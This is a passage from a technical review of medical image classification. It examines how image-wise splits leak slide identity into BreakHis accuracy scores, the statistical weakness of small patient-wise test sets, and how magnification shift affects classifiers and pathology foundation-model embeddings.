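The shuffled-label score of 0.354 shows that leakage exists, but not how much of the real score of 0.989 came from it. Shuffled labels are hard to learn because two slides that look alike may carry opposite labels. With real labels, a network that confuses one ductal carcinoma with another still correctly answers "malignant", so partial recognition of slides raises the score more than it does after the shuffle. On the other hand, a network trained on real labels can also learn real signs of cancer and may rely less on slide identity.

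### When leakage inflates a score and when it does not

The GTEx scores were the same under both splits, although the image-wise split leaked there too. A rough formula helps to explain why. Let a be the classifier's accuracy when it judges an image on its merits, r the share of images for which it goes by the slide instead, and q the accuracy of the slide's label as an answer. The score is then rq + (1 − r)a, and the inflation is

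r × (q − a)

In BreakHis, q is 1. Using the eight-class accuracy of 64.4% as a proxy for a, leakage could inflate accuracy by up to 35.6 points, and the observed gap is 29.6. In GTEx, q is also 1, since each slide shows one tissue, but liver and lung look so different that the patient-wise accuracy is 99.8%, so leakage could add at most 0.2 points. The equal scores therefore don't show whether the slide was recoverable or whether the classifier relied on it.

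Al-Showarah, Alzyadat and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found little inflation from random splitting. They trained a small network to detect invasive ductal carcinoma in patches of breast tissue, using five-fold cross-validation with the patches split either by patient or at random. Mean accuracy was 78.3% by patient and 78.7% at random, and the AUC (the probability that a random positive patch scores above a random negative one) was 0.869 and 0.865. Neither difference was statistically significant.

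In that dataset, each patch has its own label. All the patients had invasive ductal carcinoma, and one patient's slide supplies patches both with and without tumour. Recognising the slide therefore reveals at most how common tumour is on it. If the more common label on a slide is right for about three-quarters of its patches, then q is no higher than the 78% the network already achieves, and recognising the slide brings no improvement.

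Accuracy varied more between folds when images were split by patient (standard deviation 2.95 points) than when they were split at random (0.96 points). Random folds all contain the same patients and so resemble one another, which makes a model look more consistent than it would be in a new group of patients.

The network also has to be good enough to use the leaked information, so a poor score doesn't show that the split is clean. *Histo-MExNet* (Taufik, Arafath and colleagues, 2026) tested standard networks on the eight BreakHis subtypes, one magnification at a time, with a random split. At 40×, DenseNet-201 reached 80% accuracy but ResNet-50 reached only 49%, compared with 43% for always answering "ductal carcinoma".

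Brain scans are prone to leakage because neighbouring slices of one brain are nearly identical, each person has one diagnosis, and the task is hard. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites work by Yağış and colleagues in which randomly splitting slices inflated accuracy for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease by 29 to 55% across four datasets.

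The same paper, which is about retinal photographs, improves on a plain comparison of two splits by testing an image-wise model and a patient-wise model on the same two groups of images: eyes whose partner was in a training set, and eyes of patients neither model had seen. This way, neither model gets an easier test set. A BreakHis version, which nobody appears to have published, would hold out some patients entirely and split the rest by image.

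### How recent papers split BreakHis

Seven years after the warning, practice is still mixed. Taufik and colleagues also trained on all four magnifications together and reported 96.97% on eight classes. They describe a 20% test set balanced by subtype and magnification, but don't mention patients. The set has 1,582 images, which is a fifth of 7,909, rounded up. A split that kept each patient's images together would match that number only by chance. *An automatic classification of breast cancer* (2025) reports using 60% for training, 20% for validation and the rest for testing, but doesn't specify whether these are shares of images or of patients.

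A split described as patient-wise may still have been made by image. *Bridging the Gap Between Accuracy and Efficiency in AI-Based Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) reports that 60% of patients went into training, 20% into validation and 20% into testing. The image counts are 4,744, 1,580 and 1,585, each within four of an exact 60/20/20 split by image. Some patients have several times as many images as others, so a split by patient would be unlikely to match those shares so closely by chance. The researchers may have chosen patients to make the totals fit, but a split by image would explain the numbers more simply.

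In *MSWA-ResNet*, Al Sukkar, Rodan and Sleit (2026) compared their results with earlier ones and flagged several that came from splits by image, including a 2025 network's patient-level accuracy of 99.69% at 40×. Their own results, from a split by patient, were 92% at 40× and 96% at the other magnifications.

More papers now do keep patients apart, and their test sets turn out to be tiny.

| Work | Patients held out | What one patient is worth |
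|---|---|---|
| *Interpretable Deep Learning Models for Breast Cancer Diagnosis Using Medical Imaging* (2026) | about 8 | 12.5 points |
| Driessen and colleagues | 14 | 7 points |
| Ezuma and Medaiyese | about 16 | 6 points |
| Priyanka and colleagues | 16 or 17 in each of five folds | 6 points |
| Al Sukkar and colleagues | 25 | 4 points |

A perfect score on eight patients is weak evidence of high accuracy. A classifier that is right for 63% of patients would still get all eight right about one time in forty, so the usual 95% confidence interval extends down to 63%.

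Al Sukkar and colleagues' model classified 24 of 25 patients correctly, which gives the reported 96%. The sensitivity of 100% and precision of 94% show that the one error was a benign patient classified as malignant, and the test included only eight benign patients. The best standard network scored 92% at 200× and 400×, so the new design's advantage at those magnifications is one patient. The researchers' 95% interval at 200× runs from 84% to 100%. They argue that thousands of patches make the metrics statistically stable despite the small number of patients, but more patches from the same 25 people can't show how the model would perform on other patients.

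*Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models* has a similar problem. It reports an accuracy of 96.45% for DenseNet-121, with an interval from 95.51 to 97.39%, and treats 1,187 test images as independent observations. If the split was by patient, and the test images came from a dozen patients with about 96 images each, a correlation of 0.2 between errors on the same patient's images would make the variance 1 + 95 × 0.2 = 20 times as large and the interval more than four times as wide. If the split was by image, the narrow interval may be fair, but it describes accuracy on new images of patients who were also in the training set.

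Accuracy on BreakHis can depend heavily on which patients are in the test set. In *A patient-aware benchmarking of CNN and transformer architectures*, Priyanka, Narendra and Rao (2026) trained nine networks with the same settings and five patient-wise folds. All nine had a mean accuracy between 90.7% and 92.7% at telling benign from malignant tumours, but the accuracy of ResNet-50, the best on average, ranged from 81.4% to 99.3% across folds. These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers used the same held-out fold to choose the best version of each network and to report its score.

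Ashab, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *MagViT*, used the official patient-wise folds of BreakHis. Patient accuracy ranged from 85.7% to 100% across the five folds, with an average of 92.9%. The 96.4% in the abstract comes from a separate table that compares three designs.

Small test sets also affect the evaluation of foundation models. In *HistoTx*, Driessen, Malmsten and colleagues (2026) used a version of BreakHis with four subtypes, 1,132 training images and 339 validation images. The totals match the number of 40× images of those subtypes. Accuracy fell from 82% to 73% after they trained a pathology encoder further on gene activity data, and they suggest that the extra training made the encoder worse at capturing fine tissue detail. They may be right, since two other breast datasets also showed drops, though smaller ones. But if every image counts equally, nine points is about 30 images,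 only slightly more than the average of 24 from each of the 14 held-out patients.

Priyanka and colleagues ran statistical tests on all 36 pairs of networks and found no reliable difference. One of their tests, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, could not have found any, because its smallest possible p-value with five folds is 0.0625. Even with better tests, the small number of patients would limit the comparison. If each of the 82 patients is tested once, a per-patient accuracy of 92% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, three times the gap between the best and worst of the nine networks.

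## BreakHis: testing on a magnification the classifier has not seen

Splitting BreakHis by patient removes the slide shortcut but doesn't separate the magnifications, because patients on both sides of the split have images at all four. Magnification alone is almost useless for predicting the diagnosis, however, since the malignant share is between 67.7% and 69.1% at all four. A classifier that ranked images only by the malignant share at their magnification would have an AUC of 0.506, barely above chance.

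Magnification in BreakHis is therefore not a shortcut in the strict sense. Classifiers trained at one magnification can still do badly at another because of domain shift (the images they are used on look different from the training images).

### Shortcut and domain shift

Let m be the magnification, y the diagnosis and x the image. Magnification can serve as a shortcut if P(y | m), the probability of malignancy at a given magnification, varies with m in the training data. It causes domain shift if P(x | y, m) varies with m, meaning that tumours with the same diagnosis look different at different magnifications. In BreakHis, P(y | m) is nearly constant, but P(x | y, m) changes a great deal. A nucleus 10 µm wide is about 20 pixels wide in a 40× image and 200 in a 400× image. After the common step of shrinking both images to 224 pixels across, it is about 6 pixels wide in one and 64 in the other.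 A network that has learned to detect nuclei of one width may miss them at another.

Unequal sampling would turn magnification into a true shortcut. A laboratory might photograph benign tumours only at 40× and 100×, because the architecture is enough for the diagnosis, but photograph malignant tumours at all four magnifications in order to grade them. Deleting the 1,211 benign images at 200× and 400× from BreakHis would produce such a dataset. The 2,622 remaining images at those magnifications would all be malignant, so a classifier could label them correctly from magnification alone. A patient-wise split would not expose this shortcut, because the laboratory photographs its new patients in the same way. At a hospital that photographs every tumour at 400×, a classifier using the shortcut would misclassify every benign tumour as malignant.

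A network can use this shortcut only if it can recognise magnification, and Bayramoglu, Kannala and Heikkilä (2016) showed in *Deep Learning for Magnification Independent Breast Cancer Histopathology Image Classification* that it can. They trained a small network with two equally weighted outputs, one for malignancy and one for magnification. On new patients it identified the magnification 80.1% of the time, against 25% by guessing. Its malignancy score was 82.1%, compared with 83.3% for a similar network without the magnification output. A network can therefore encode magnification in the layers it uses for diagnosis with only a small drop in its malignancy score. Because this network was trained to recognise magnification, the result doesn't show how much information about magnification an encoder trained only for diagnosis would record.

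### Training at one magnification and testing at another

The simplest test of domain shift is to train a classifier at one magnification and test it at each of the others. Gupta and Bhavsar (2017), in *Breast Cancer Histopathological Image Classification*, did this using six hand-designed measures of colour and texture, with a set of standard classifiers that voted on each image. They split the data by patient and averaged the results over five random splits.

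*Magnification Invariant Medical Image Analysis* (Jeevan, Kurian and Sethi, 2024) repeated the test with eight kinds of neural network, all trained from scratch. The table shows the results for four of them alongside the earlier results. ResNet-34 is a smaller relative of ResNet-50. ViT-S and Swin-B are transformers, which cut an image into small squares and learn how the squares relate. WaveMix uses wavelet transforms, which separate coarse patterns from fine ones.

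| Accuracy (%) | Train 40×, test 40× | Train 40×, test 400× | Train 400×, test 400× | Train 400×, test 40× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Bhavsar | 84.9 | 70.5 | 82.9 | 85.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 94.7 | 84.1 | 96.4 | 78.2 |
| ViT-S | 89.7 | 69.0 | 90.7 | 86.2 |
| Swin-B | 91.5 | 70.7 | 91.8 | 88.0 |
| WaveMix | 96.0 | 90.7 | 97.7 | 89.3 |

Three of the classifiers scored about 70% when trained at 40× and tested at 400×, which is close to what a classifier would get by always answering "malignant". Gupta and Bhavsar attribute their classifier's drop to the large difference in texture between the two magnifications, but they point out that there was no drop in the opposite direction. When trained at 400×, their classifier did slightly better at 40× than at 400×.

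The middle magnifications transferred better. In the 2017 test, training at 100× averaged 87.1% across all four magnifications, almost the same as the 87.5% from training on all four together. This could matter in places with few microscopes, one of the study's motivations.

WaveMix was the most stable network, with an accuracy of at least 87% for every pair of magnifications. Jeevan and colleagues credit its handling of patterns at several scales. But they divided the images at each magnification in the ratio 7:1:2 and don't mention patients, so a network trained at 40× was probably tested on 400× images of slides from its training set. A slide's stain colour stays much the same when the objective changes, so the network could recognise slides across magnifications. The 87% minimum also applies only to plain accuracy. When the researchers gave the benign and malignant classes equal weight,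 WaveMix's score for training at 40× and testing at 400× was 81.2% instead of 90.7%.

Transfer is harder with eight subtypes. Taufik and colleagues trained three versions of their model at 100× and tested them at the other magnifications. Accuracy was 68 to 78% at 40×, about 72 to 73% at 200×, and 51 to 55% at 400×, where models trained at 400× reached 88 to 91%. Always answering "ductal carcinoma" would score about 43%. The percentages match counts out of all 1,820 images at 400× (51.15% is 931 images), so the test apparently included every patient whose 100× images the models had trained on, and accuracy was low even though the models could have recognised the slides.

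The models' uncertainty estimates also did little to identify errors. When the EfficientNetV2-S version was trained at 100× and tested at 40×, its estimated uncertainty was almost the same for wrong predictions as for right ones.

### Leaving one magnification out

Training on several magnifications at once is an obvious remedy. Bayramoglu and colleagues trained a network on all four, and it scored between 82.1% and 84.6% at each. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Magnification-independent Histopathological Image Classification with Similarity-based Multi-scale Embeddings*, also trained their network on all four, and trained it to give images with the same diagnosis similar embeddings. The MagViT model of Ashab and colleagues takes images at all four magnifications together, learns how much weight to give each, and leaves out any that are missing.

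None of these tests involves an unseen magnification. Taufik and colleagues call joint training the definitive answer to magnification shift, but their evidence is 97% accuracy on the four magnifications used in training. A hospital with a different camera could produce images with a pixel size that the model has not seen.

Leave-one-magnification-out testing comes closer to that situation, since the developer trains on three magnifications and tests on the fourth. Ezuma and Medaiyese cite an early study by Sikaroudi and colleagues in which scores averaged 80.1% for telling benign from malignant tumours and 49.1% for the eight subtypes. Always choosing the most common class would score 68.6% and about 44%, respectively.

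Ezuma and Medaiyese ran the test in 2026 with ResNet-50. They divided the patients into 64% for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing, then removed images at the held-out magnification from the training and validation sets. The same test patients therefore appear in all four tests.

Their baseline, an ordinary network, had a high AUC at every held-out magnification, from 0.936 at 400× to 0.981 at 100×, and caught at least 93% of malignant images each time. Its weakness was specificity, the share of benign images it called benign. This was 0.962 at 100× and 0.814 at 400×, but only 0.667 at 200× and 0.654 at 40×, where it called about a third of the benign images malignant.

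Since the patients are the same each time, a few difficult patients can't by themselves explain a range from 0.654 to 0.962. But the test doesn't show that the missing magnification caused the errors, because benign tumours may be harder to recognise at 40×. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need a second network trained on the same patients with the 40× images included, but they didn't report one.

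### How gradient reversal works

Ezuma and Medaiyese then tried to make the encoder ignore magnification. Besides the encoder f and the diagnostic classifier g, their second model has a magnification classifier h, which takes the same embedding and gives a probability for each of the three training magnifications. The model has two losses. L_path is the cross-entropy loss for the diagnosis, and L_mag is the equivalent for magnification:

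L_mag = −log(probability that h gives to the true magnification)

L_mag is near 0 when h is confident and right. It is log 3, or about 1.10, when h spreads its guess evenly over the three magnifications. The training objective sets the parts of the model against each other:

min over f and g, max over h: L_path − λ L_mag

The number λ sets how much weight the encoder gives to hiding magnification. One training step goes as follows.

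1. The encoder computes embeddings for a batch of images, and g and h make their predictions from them.
2. The training program computes the gradient of each loss, which gives the direction in which to change each weight.
3. The weights of g change so as to reduce L_path, and the weights of h change so as to reduce L_mag. Both classifiers get better at their tasks.
4. A gradient reversal layer sits between h and the encoder. It passes the embedding forward unchanged, but on the way back it flips the sign of the magnification gradient. The encoder's weights therefore change so as to reduce L_path and increase L_mag.

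With a step size η, the encoder's update is

f ← f − η (∂L_path/∂f − λ ∂L_mag/∂f)

If an embedding feature helps h distinguish 100× from 200×, this update weakens it, unless it improves diagnosis enough to outweigh the penalty.

Hiding magnification may have a drawback, because a network needs the scale to judge real size. A 10 µm nucleus at 100× and a 25 µm nucleus at 40× both span 50 pixels, but the first could be benign, while the second is suspiciously large. An encoder that has discarded all information about scale can't tell them apart by their width in pixels, although it can still compare each nucleus with its neighbours. A high λ makes the encoder more likely to discard this information. The paper does not report λ, so it is hard to judge how strongly the training suppressed magnification.

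### Better ranking, more false alarms

The table compares the baseline with the gradient reversal model. Sensitivity is the share of malignant images that the model called malignant.

| Held out | AUC, baseline | AUC, reversal | Sensitivity, baseline | Sensitivity, reversal | Specificity, baseline | Specificity, reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40× | 0.950 | 0.963 | 0.959 | 0.972 | 0.654 | 0.589 |
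| 100× | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.945 | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.865 |
| 200× | 0.962 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.981 | 0.667 | 0.794 |
| 400× | 0.936 | 0.934 | 0.931 | 0.958 | 0.814 | 0.686 |

The clearest gain was at 200×, where every measure improved. Both 100× and 200× lie between two training magnifications, which makes them the easiest cases for the method, but at 100× specificity fell by almost ten points. Specificity also fell at 40× and 400×. The paper's conclusion that gradient reversal consistently beat the baseline in discrimination holds for AUC at three of the four magnifications, but overall accuracy improved only at 200×.

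AUC can rise while specificity falls because AUC depends only on how the model ranks images, whereas specificity also depends on the cutoff above which the model labels them malignant. Sensitivity rose at every magnification, so the new model was more likely to label an image malignant. At 40× and 100×, a higher cutoff might recover the lost specificity and keep much of the benefit of the better ranking, but a developer has to choose the cutoff without any images from the new magnification.

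One patient could account for any of these differences. The reported specificities correspond to 107 benign test images at 40×, 104 at 100×, 102 at 200× and 86 at 400×. These come from about five people, a fifth of the 24 benign patients, each with about 20 images per magnification. With gradient reversal, the classifier got 7, 10 and 11 fewer images right at 40×, 100× and 400×, and 13 more at 200×. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

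Ezuma and Medaiyese also measured the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for malignant, 0 for benign):

Brier score = average of (ŷ − y)²

Gradient reversal scored 0.063, against 0.089 for the baseline. Lower scores are better, and always predicting the overall malignant share would give about 0.215. The probabilities improved overall, but these scores pool the predictions for all four held-out magnifications, so a large gain at 200× could hide worse probabilities at 40×. The score also improves with better ranking, so it does not measure calibration alone.

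The researchers also tested an alternative remedy, adding synthetic tumour images to the training set from two image generators, one trained on benign images and the other on malignant ones. AUC rose from 0.950 to 0.964 when 40× was held out, but fell from 0.936 to 0.893 when 400× was held out. The generators were trained only on images from the three training magnifications, so they could add variety within those magnifications but had no examples of the fourth.

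### Does the encoder still record magnification?

Ezuma and Medaiyese did not train a new classifier to predict magnification from their finished embeddings. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), a study of text classifiers, uses the appropriate procedure. After adversarial training, it trains a new classifier to predict the attribute from the trained encoder's embeddings.

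Such tests can recover attributes that training was supposed to remove. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) describes models whose built-in adversary got steadily worse at predicting the attributes meant to be removed. A simple logistic regression, trained afterwards on the same embeddings, still recovered considerable information about those attributes. The encoder is trained only against its own adversary, and a weak adversary may miss patterns that a new probe can use. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows theoretically how this kind of removal can fail.

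Removing an attribute is also harder when it correlates with the main task, because the encoder needs some of the same information for both. This is less of a problem for magnification in BreakHis, which is almost unrelated to the diagnosis. However, when 40× is held out, h never receives a 40× image, and the encoder is not trained to place 40× images near the others. A probe on the finished embeddings should therefore include all four magnifications.

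The paper offers indirect evidence from sparse signatures instead of a probe. For each held-out magnification, the researchers fitted a classifier to the embeddings with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and called the embedding numbers with nonzero weights the signature. They compared signatures using the Jaccard index, the count of numbers in both signatures divided by the count in either. With gradient reversal, the average signature shrank from 1,074 numbers to 306, and the signatures from the 100× and 200× tests overlapped almost completely, with a Jaccard index of 0.99. The baseline's signatures hardly overlapped.

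The sizes of the signatures weaken this evidence. The baseline's signatures had 90, 117, 2,048 and 2,042 numbers in the four tests. A signature of 90 numbers can't have a Jaccard index above about 0.04 with one of 2,048, however stable the features are. The two matching signatures from gradient reversal had 512 and 505 numbers. The paper does not state the length of that model's embedding, but 512 is a common length for a shortened one. If the embedding had only 512 numbers, both signatures kept nearly all of them, which would be enough to produce an overlap of 0.99. Even a stable signature would show only that the diagnosis depends on similar features in each test. Magnification could still be recoverable from those features or from the rest.

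### Magnification as a training signal

A different approach is to use magnification to teach the encoder. Chhipa, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Magnification Prior*, pretrained networks on BreakHis without using any diagnoses. They took two images of the same sample at different magnifications and trained the network to give them similar embeddings. For a pair with embeddings z₁ and z₂ (after a small extra network), the loss is

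L = −log [ exp(sim(z₁, z₂) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ_k exp(sim(z₁, z_k) ÷ τ) ]

sim measures how similar two embeddings are, τ controls how strongly the loss penalizes high similarity to images other than the partner, and the sum runs over all the other images in the batch. The loss falls when the network can pick out the partner image from the rest.

The case for this method is that the magnification labels need no extra annotation and that it trains the encoder to keep what several views of a tumour have in common, whereas gradient reversal only penalises signs of magnification. The benefit was clearest when few images had diagnosis labels. With only 20% of the images labelled for the final training, EfficientNet-b2 reached a patient-level accuracy of 88.8% after pretraining with the best way of choosing pairs, against 86.3% for the same network pretrained only on photographs.

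The gains were much smaller on an unseen magnification. When the researchers trained the final classifier on three magnifications and tested it on the fourth, choosing both magnifications of each pair at random gave an average image-level accuracy of 83.9%, compared with 82.8% without the pairs. At 400×, patient-level accuracy fell slightly, from 80.3% to 79.9%. The standard deviations across the five folds were mostly between 5 and 10 points, so these differences could be due to chance. The researchers may also have included images from the held-out magnification in pretraining, since they describe pretraining on 60% of BreakHis at all four magnifications.

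The method may also strengthen slide recognition. Both images in a pair come from the same slide, so they share its staining and section thickness, and the encoder may find it easiest to match them by recognising the slide. The images' positions on the slide aren't recorded, so the two may not show the same cells. Chhipa and colleagues describe five folds that follow the overall class distribution, but they don't mention keeping each patient's images in a single fold. If a patient's images are spread across folds, an encoder that has become better at recognising slides would score higher at every magnification without having learned anything more about tumours.

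## Magnification in the embeddings of pathology foundation models

The networks in the BreakHis tests learned from a few thousand images taken in one laboratory, whereas foundation models learn from millions of patches cut from whole slides, at scales their developers choose. UNI, Virchow and Prov-GigaPath trained mainly at 0.5 microns per pixel, which is 20× on a scanner. Virchow2 trained on a mix of 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 microns per pixel (40×, 20×, 10× and 5×). In *Mind the Gap*, Möllers, Hense and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of scale affects the embeddings of public models and of small encoders of their own.

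For their own encoders, they used DINOv2 to pretrain small vision transformers, with embeddings of 384 numbers, on patches from 200,000 slides. Only the choice of scales differed. Some encoders trained at a single scale, some on equal shares of the four standard scales, and some on scales drawn from anywhere between 0.25 and 2.0. The last method, continuous magnification sampling, needs no new scans. To make a patch at scale t from an image at scale s, the training program crops a square and resizes it:

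crop width = patch width × t ÷ s

For a 224-pixel patch at 1.5 microns per pixel, it can crop 336 pixels from an image at 1.0 and shrink them to 224.

The team then computed embeddings for 10,000 patches at each scale from slides held out of training. In a t-SNE plot of the four-scale encoder, the patches grouped strongly by magnification. The average embeddings of neighbouring scales were also more alike than those of distant scales, so the embeddings varied with magnification along something like a continuous axis. This is unsurprising, since DINOv2 matches crops of the same patch and does little to bring a 10× view of a gland closer to a 40× view of it. Virchow2 showed the same arrangement with less distinct groups, and magnification helped to organise the embeddings of every public encoder in the paper's appendix. The paper reports no probe accuracy for magnification, but a probe should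 predict it easily because the groups are already visible in two dimensions.

### How training at one scale helps at another

The paper models an encoder's training at a scale y as a signal that comes from all the patches it has seen, with nearby scales contributing most. A kernel K(x, y) sets how much a patch at scale x helps at scale y:

K(x, y) = (smaller of x and y ÷ larger of x and y)²

This is the ratio of the areas of tissue that the two patches cover. If p(x) is the share of training patches at scale x, the signal at y is

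S(y) = ∫ p(x) K(x, y) dx

With four equally common scales, the integral becomes an average of four kernel values. At 1.5 microns per pixel, which lies between two training scales, it is

S(1.5) = ¼ × (0.028 + 0.111 + 0.444 + 0.563) = 0.286

The same sum gives 0.39 at 1.0 and 0.33 at 2.0, and the signal is weakest almost exactly at 1.5. Continuous sampling with equal weight on every scale raises the signal at 1.5 to about 0.50. It lowers the signal at 0.25 from 0.33 to about 0.13, because most of its patches are much coarser than 0.25.

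The team also derived two non-uniform ways of sampling magnifications. One is designed to maximise the total signal and favours the middle of the range, where a patch helps at both lower and higher magnifications. The other is designed to make the weakest signal as strong as possible and oversamples both ends of the range.

The team checked the model with RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions the embeddings effectively spread over. The score would be 1 if the embeddings all lay along a single line and 384 if they spread evenly over every dimension.

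The effective rank of single-scale encoders fell smoothly, by up to 40%, as the test images moved away from the training scale. The four-scale encoder avoided such large losses but dipped at 0.375, 0.75 and 1.5, most deeply at 1.5. Continuous sampling removed the dips, although its lowest rank was slightly below that of the four-scale encoder. The model fits these results well, partly because the team chose its kernel over another, 1 ÷ (1 + |x − y|), to better match the measured ranks.

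### Accuracy between the standard scales

To test whether a higher rank leads to better diagnoses, the team built TCGA-MS, which has 16 tumour subtypes from the kidney, stomach, breast and connective tissue, with eight slides of each and patches at seven scales. They trained a simple classifier on the frozen embeddings at the four standard scales and tested it at all seven, on patients left out of training. The table shows balanced accuracy for a linear classifier, where guessing would give 6.25%.

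| Microns per pixel | Four scales | Continuous, equal weight | Continuous, more weight in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19.9% | 20.3% | 20.1% |
| 0.375 | 19.2% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| 0.5 | 23.1% | 24.1% | 24.3% |
| 0.75 | 22.4% | 25.9% | 26.1% |
| 1.0 | 25.8% | 26.8% | 26.9% |
| 1.5 | 22.9% | 26.5% | 27.3% |
| 2.0 | 24.7% | 26.2% | 27.3% |

The four-scale encoder is less accurate at each of the three scales missing from its training. Continuous sampling raised accuracy most at 1.5 microns per pixel, by 4.4 points, and did not lower it at the standard scales. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, the gain at 1.5 microns per pixel was 2.7 points. Images at such scales are easy to produce by accident. For example, shrinking a 40× BreakHis image to 224 pixels across gives about 1.5 microns per pixel.

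The final classifier was not trained on patches at 1.5 either, whichever encoder it used, so the dip measures how well the encoder and classifier together perform at a new scale. Training the classifier on such patches might recover some of the loss. The benchmark is also small, with one or two test slides per subtype in each fold, and the paper's error bars show variation across repeated pretraining runs but not the effect of which patients were chosen. Comparing the encoders on the same slides makes this less of a problem, and the gains appear at all three intermediate scales.

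The signal model predicted accuracy less well at the fine end. It predicted that continuous sampling would do worse than four-scale sampling at 0.25, where it has well under half the signal, but the two scored about the same. Oversampling both ends gave the highest worst-case rank but did not improve accuracy there. The researchers suggest that tumour subtyping may not need the finest detail and that counting mitoses might be a better test.

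The larger models UNI, Virchow and Prov-GigaPath also lost accuracy progressively as the test images moved away from 0.5 microns per pixel. At 2.0 they trailed Virchow2 by up to 12 points on TCGA-MS, though the encoders also differ in size and training data, so scale may not account for the whole gap. Virchow2's accuracy dipped slightly between its training scales. At 1.5 microns per pixel, its nearest-neighbour accuracy was 1.5 points below a straight line between its scores at 1.0 and 2.0.

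The best encoder at one scale may therefore not be the best at another. UNI2 did best at 0.25 and 0.5, while Atlas was stronger at 1.0 and 2.0. (Several of the paper's researchers also helped to build Atlas.)

### Breast lesions at seven scales

The second benchmark, BRACS-MS, is closer to the BreakHis problem. It uses 269 slides from BRACS, a public collection of breast slides, and covers six lesion types: benign changes, usual ductal hyperplasia, flat epithelial atypia, atypical ductal hyperplasia, ductal carcinoma in situ and invasive carcinoma. The team cropped squares of seven sizes around one point in each marked region and resized them all to 224 pixels, so each lesion appears at seven scales. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

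| Microns per pixel | Neighbours, four scales | Neighbours, continuous | Linear, four scales | Linear, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31.1% | 30.8% | 33.1% | 34.1% |
| 0.5 | 34.8% | 36.2% | 39.4% | 40.5% |
| 1.0 | 41.5% | 42.5% | 45.9% | 46.6% |
| 1.5 | 38.4% | 42.2% | 47.9% | 48.1% |
| 2.0 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |

With the nearest-neighbour classifier, continuous sampling (with equal weight on every scale) gained nearly 4 points at 1.5. With the linear classifier it gained 0.2, well within the noise, and the four-scale encoder had no dip there. The linear classifier may have learned to ignore the directions that track scale. On TCGA-MS, however, the gain at 1.5 was larger with the linear classifier than with the nearest-neighbour one, so a low rank between scales doesn't reliably predict a diagnostic loss.

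Scale had a much larger effect than the sampling method. Linear accuracy rose from about a third at 0.25 µm per pixel to nearly half at 1.5 µm per pixel. Each patch is 224 pixels wide, so it covers 56 µm of tissue at the finest scale and 448 µm at the coarsest. The benchmark can't separate the benefit of a wider view from the effect of coarser pixels.

### Should an embedding record scale?

Pathologists use real size, which is one reason to keep scale in the embedding. *Mind the Gap* leaves scale information in place, since continuous sampling only changes which scales the encoder sees. An older method, *Self-Path* (2020), used magnification prediction as a training task, on the grounds that a specialist can guess the magnification from the size of the structures in an image. An encoder that learns to do this also learns how large those structures usually look at each scale.

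*Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested four foundation models on the BRACS dataset. Usual and atypical ductal hyperplasia differ in the appearance of their cells. The usual form needs only follow-up, while the atypical form often leads to surgery. Classifiers separated marked regions of the two better as magnification rose from 2.5× to 10×, but did not improve beyond 20×.

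Atypical hyperplasia and low-grade carcinoma in situ look alike at high magnification. Pathologists distinguish them by extent, with a cutoff of about 2 mm or two duct spaces. A 224-pixel patch at 20× is 0.11 mm wide, so it takes 18 in a row to span 2 mm. To measure extent, a classifier that combines patches needs information about how much tissue each one covers. If the embedding does not preserve scale, that information must come from elsewhere.

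An image's scale can often be read from its file, which normally records the microns per pixel. A developer can then resize every image to one scale or give the classifier the pixel size as an extra input. But some files lack this information. Hernandez and colleagues found no usable resolution data in the files of HISTAI, a public slide archive, and relied on the archive's statement that the slides were at 20×. If an encoder's features capture scale, they could at least be used to flag images whose stated scale looks wrong.

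None of these studies compares encoders with and without scale information on a diagnosis that depends on size. The closest test is gradient reversal on BreakHis, where specificity dropped, but lost size information is only one possible reason for the drop.

The argument against organising an embedding by scale is that a classifier trained at one scale can then fail at another. Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues (2025) showed this on brain tissue in *Magnification-Aware Distillation (MAD)*. They trained a linear classifier on 10× patches to recognise five classes, such as grey and white matter, and applied it to 40× patches without retraining. They scored it by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true areas by their combined area.

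| Encoder | Score at 10× | Score at 40× | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-aligned encoder | 0.888 | 0.858 | 96.7% |
| UNI2 | 0.891 | 0.802 | 90.0% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.888 | 0.725 | 81.6% |
| Virchow2 | 0.887 | 0.718 | 81.0% |
| Ordinary DINOv2, same brain slides | 0.889 | 0.576 | 64.8% |

Virchow2 was trained at both 10× and 40×, yet a plot of its embeddings showed patches from the two scales clearly separated. The ordinary DINOv2 encoder had also seen several scales of the same brain slides, and its performance fell the most. Training on several scales therefore does not guarantee that a classifier will transfer between them. During training of the scale-aligned encoder, by contrast, one network received a low-magnification patch while another received closer views of the same tissue and had to match the first network's output.

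Alignment did not reduce performance at 10×, where all the encoders scored about the same. However, telling grey matter from white is a coarse task that doesn't require the measured size of a nucleus, and the test slides came from 11 patients at most. The result shows that an encoder can be made stable across scales, but not that it would still keep the information a pathologist needs to separate atypical hyperplasia from carcinoma in situ. For many uses, it is simpler to train the final classifier at every scale at which it will be used, which leaves the size information in the embeddings.

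Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since used continuous sampling to train a larger model. In *DaX*, they pretrained an encoder on 104,569 slides at scales varying continuously between 2.5× and 20×, citing the weakness of fixed scales. It had the highest average score of the models they compared on 161 tasks. But they changed several parts of the training at once and tested only at 10× and 20×, so it is unclear from their results how much continuous sampling helped or whether it closed the gaps between scales.

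### Encoders agree less at high magnification

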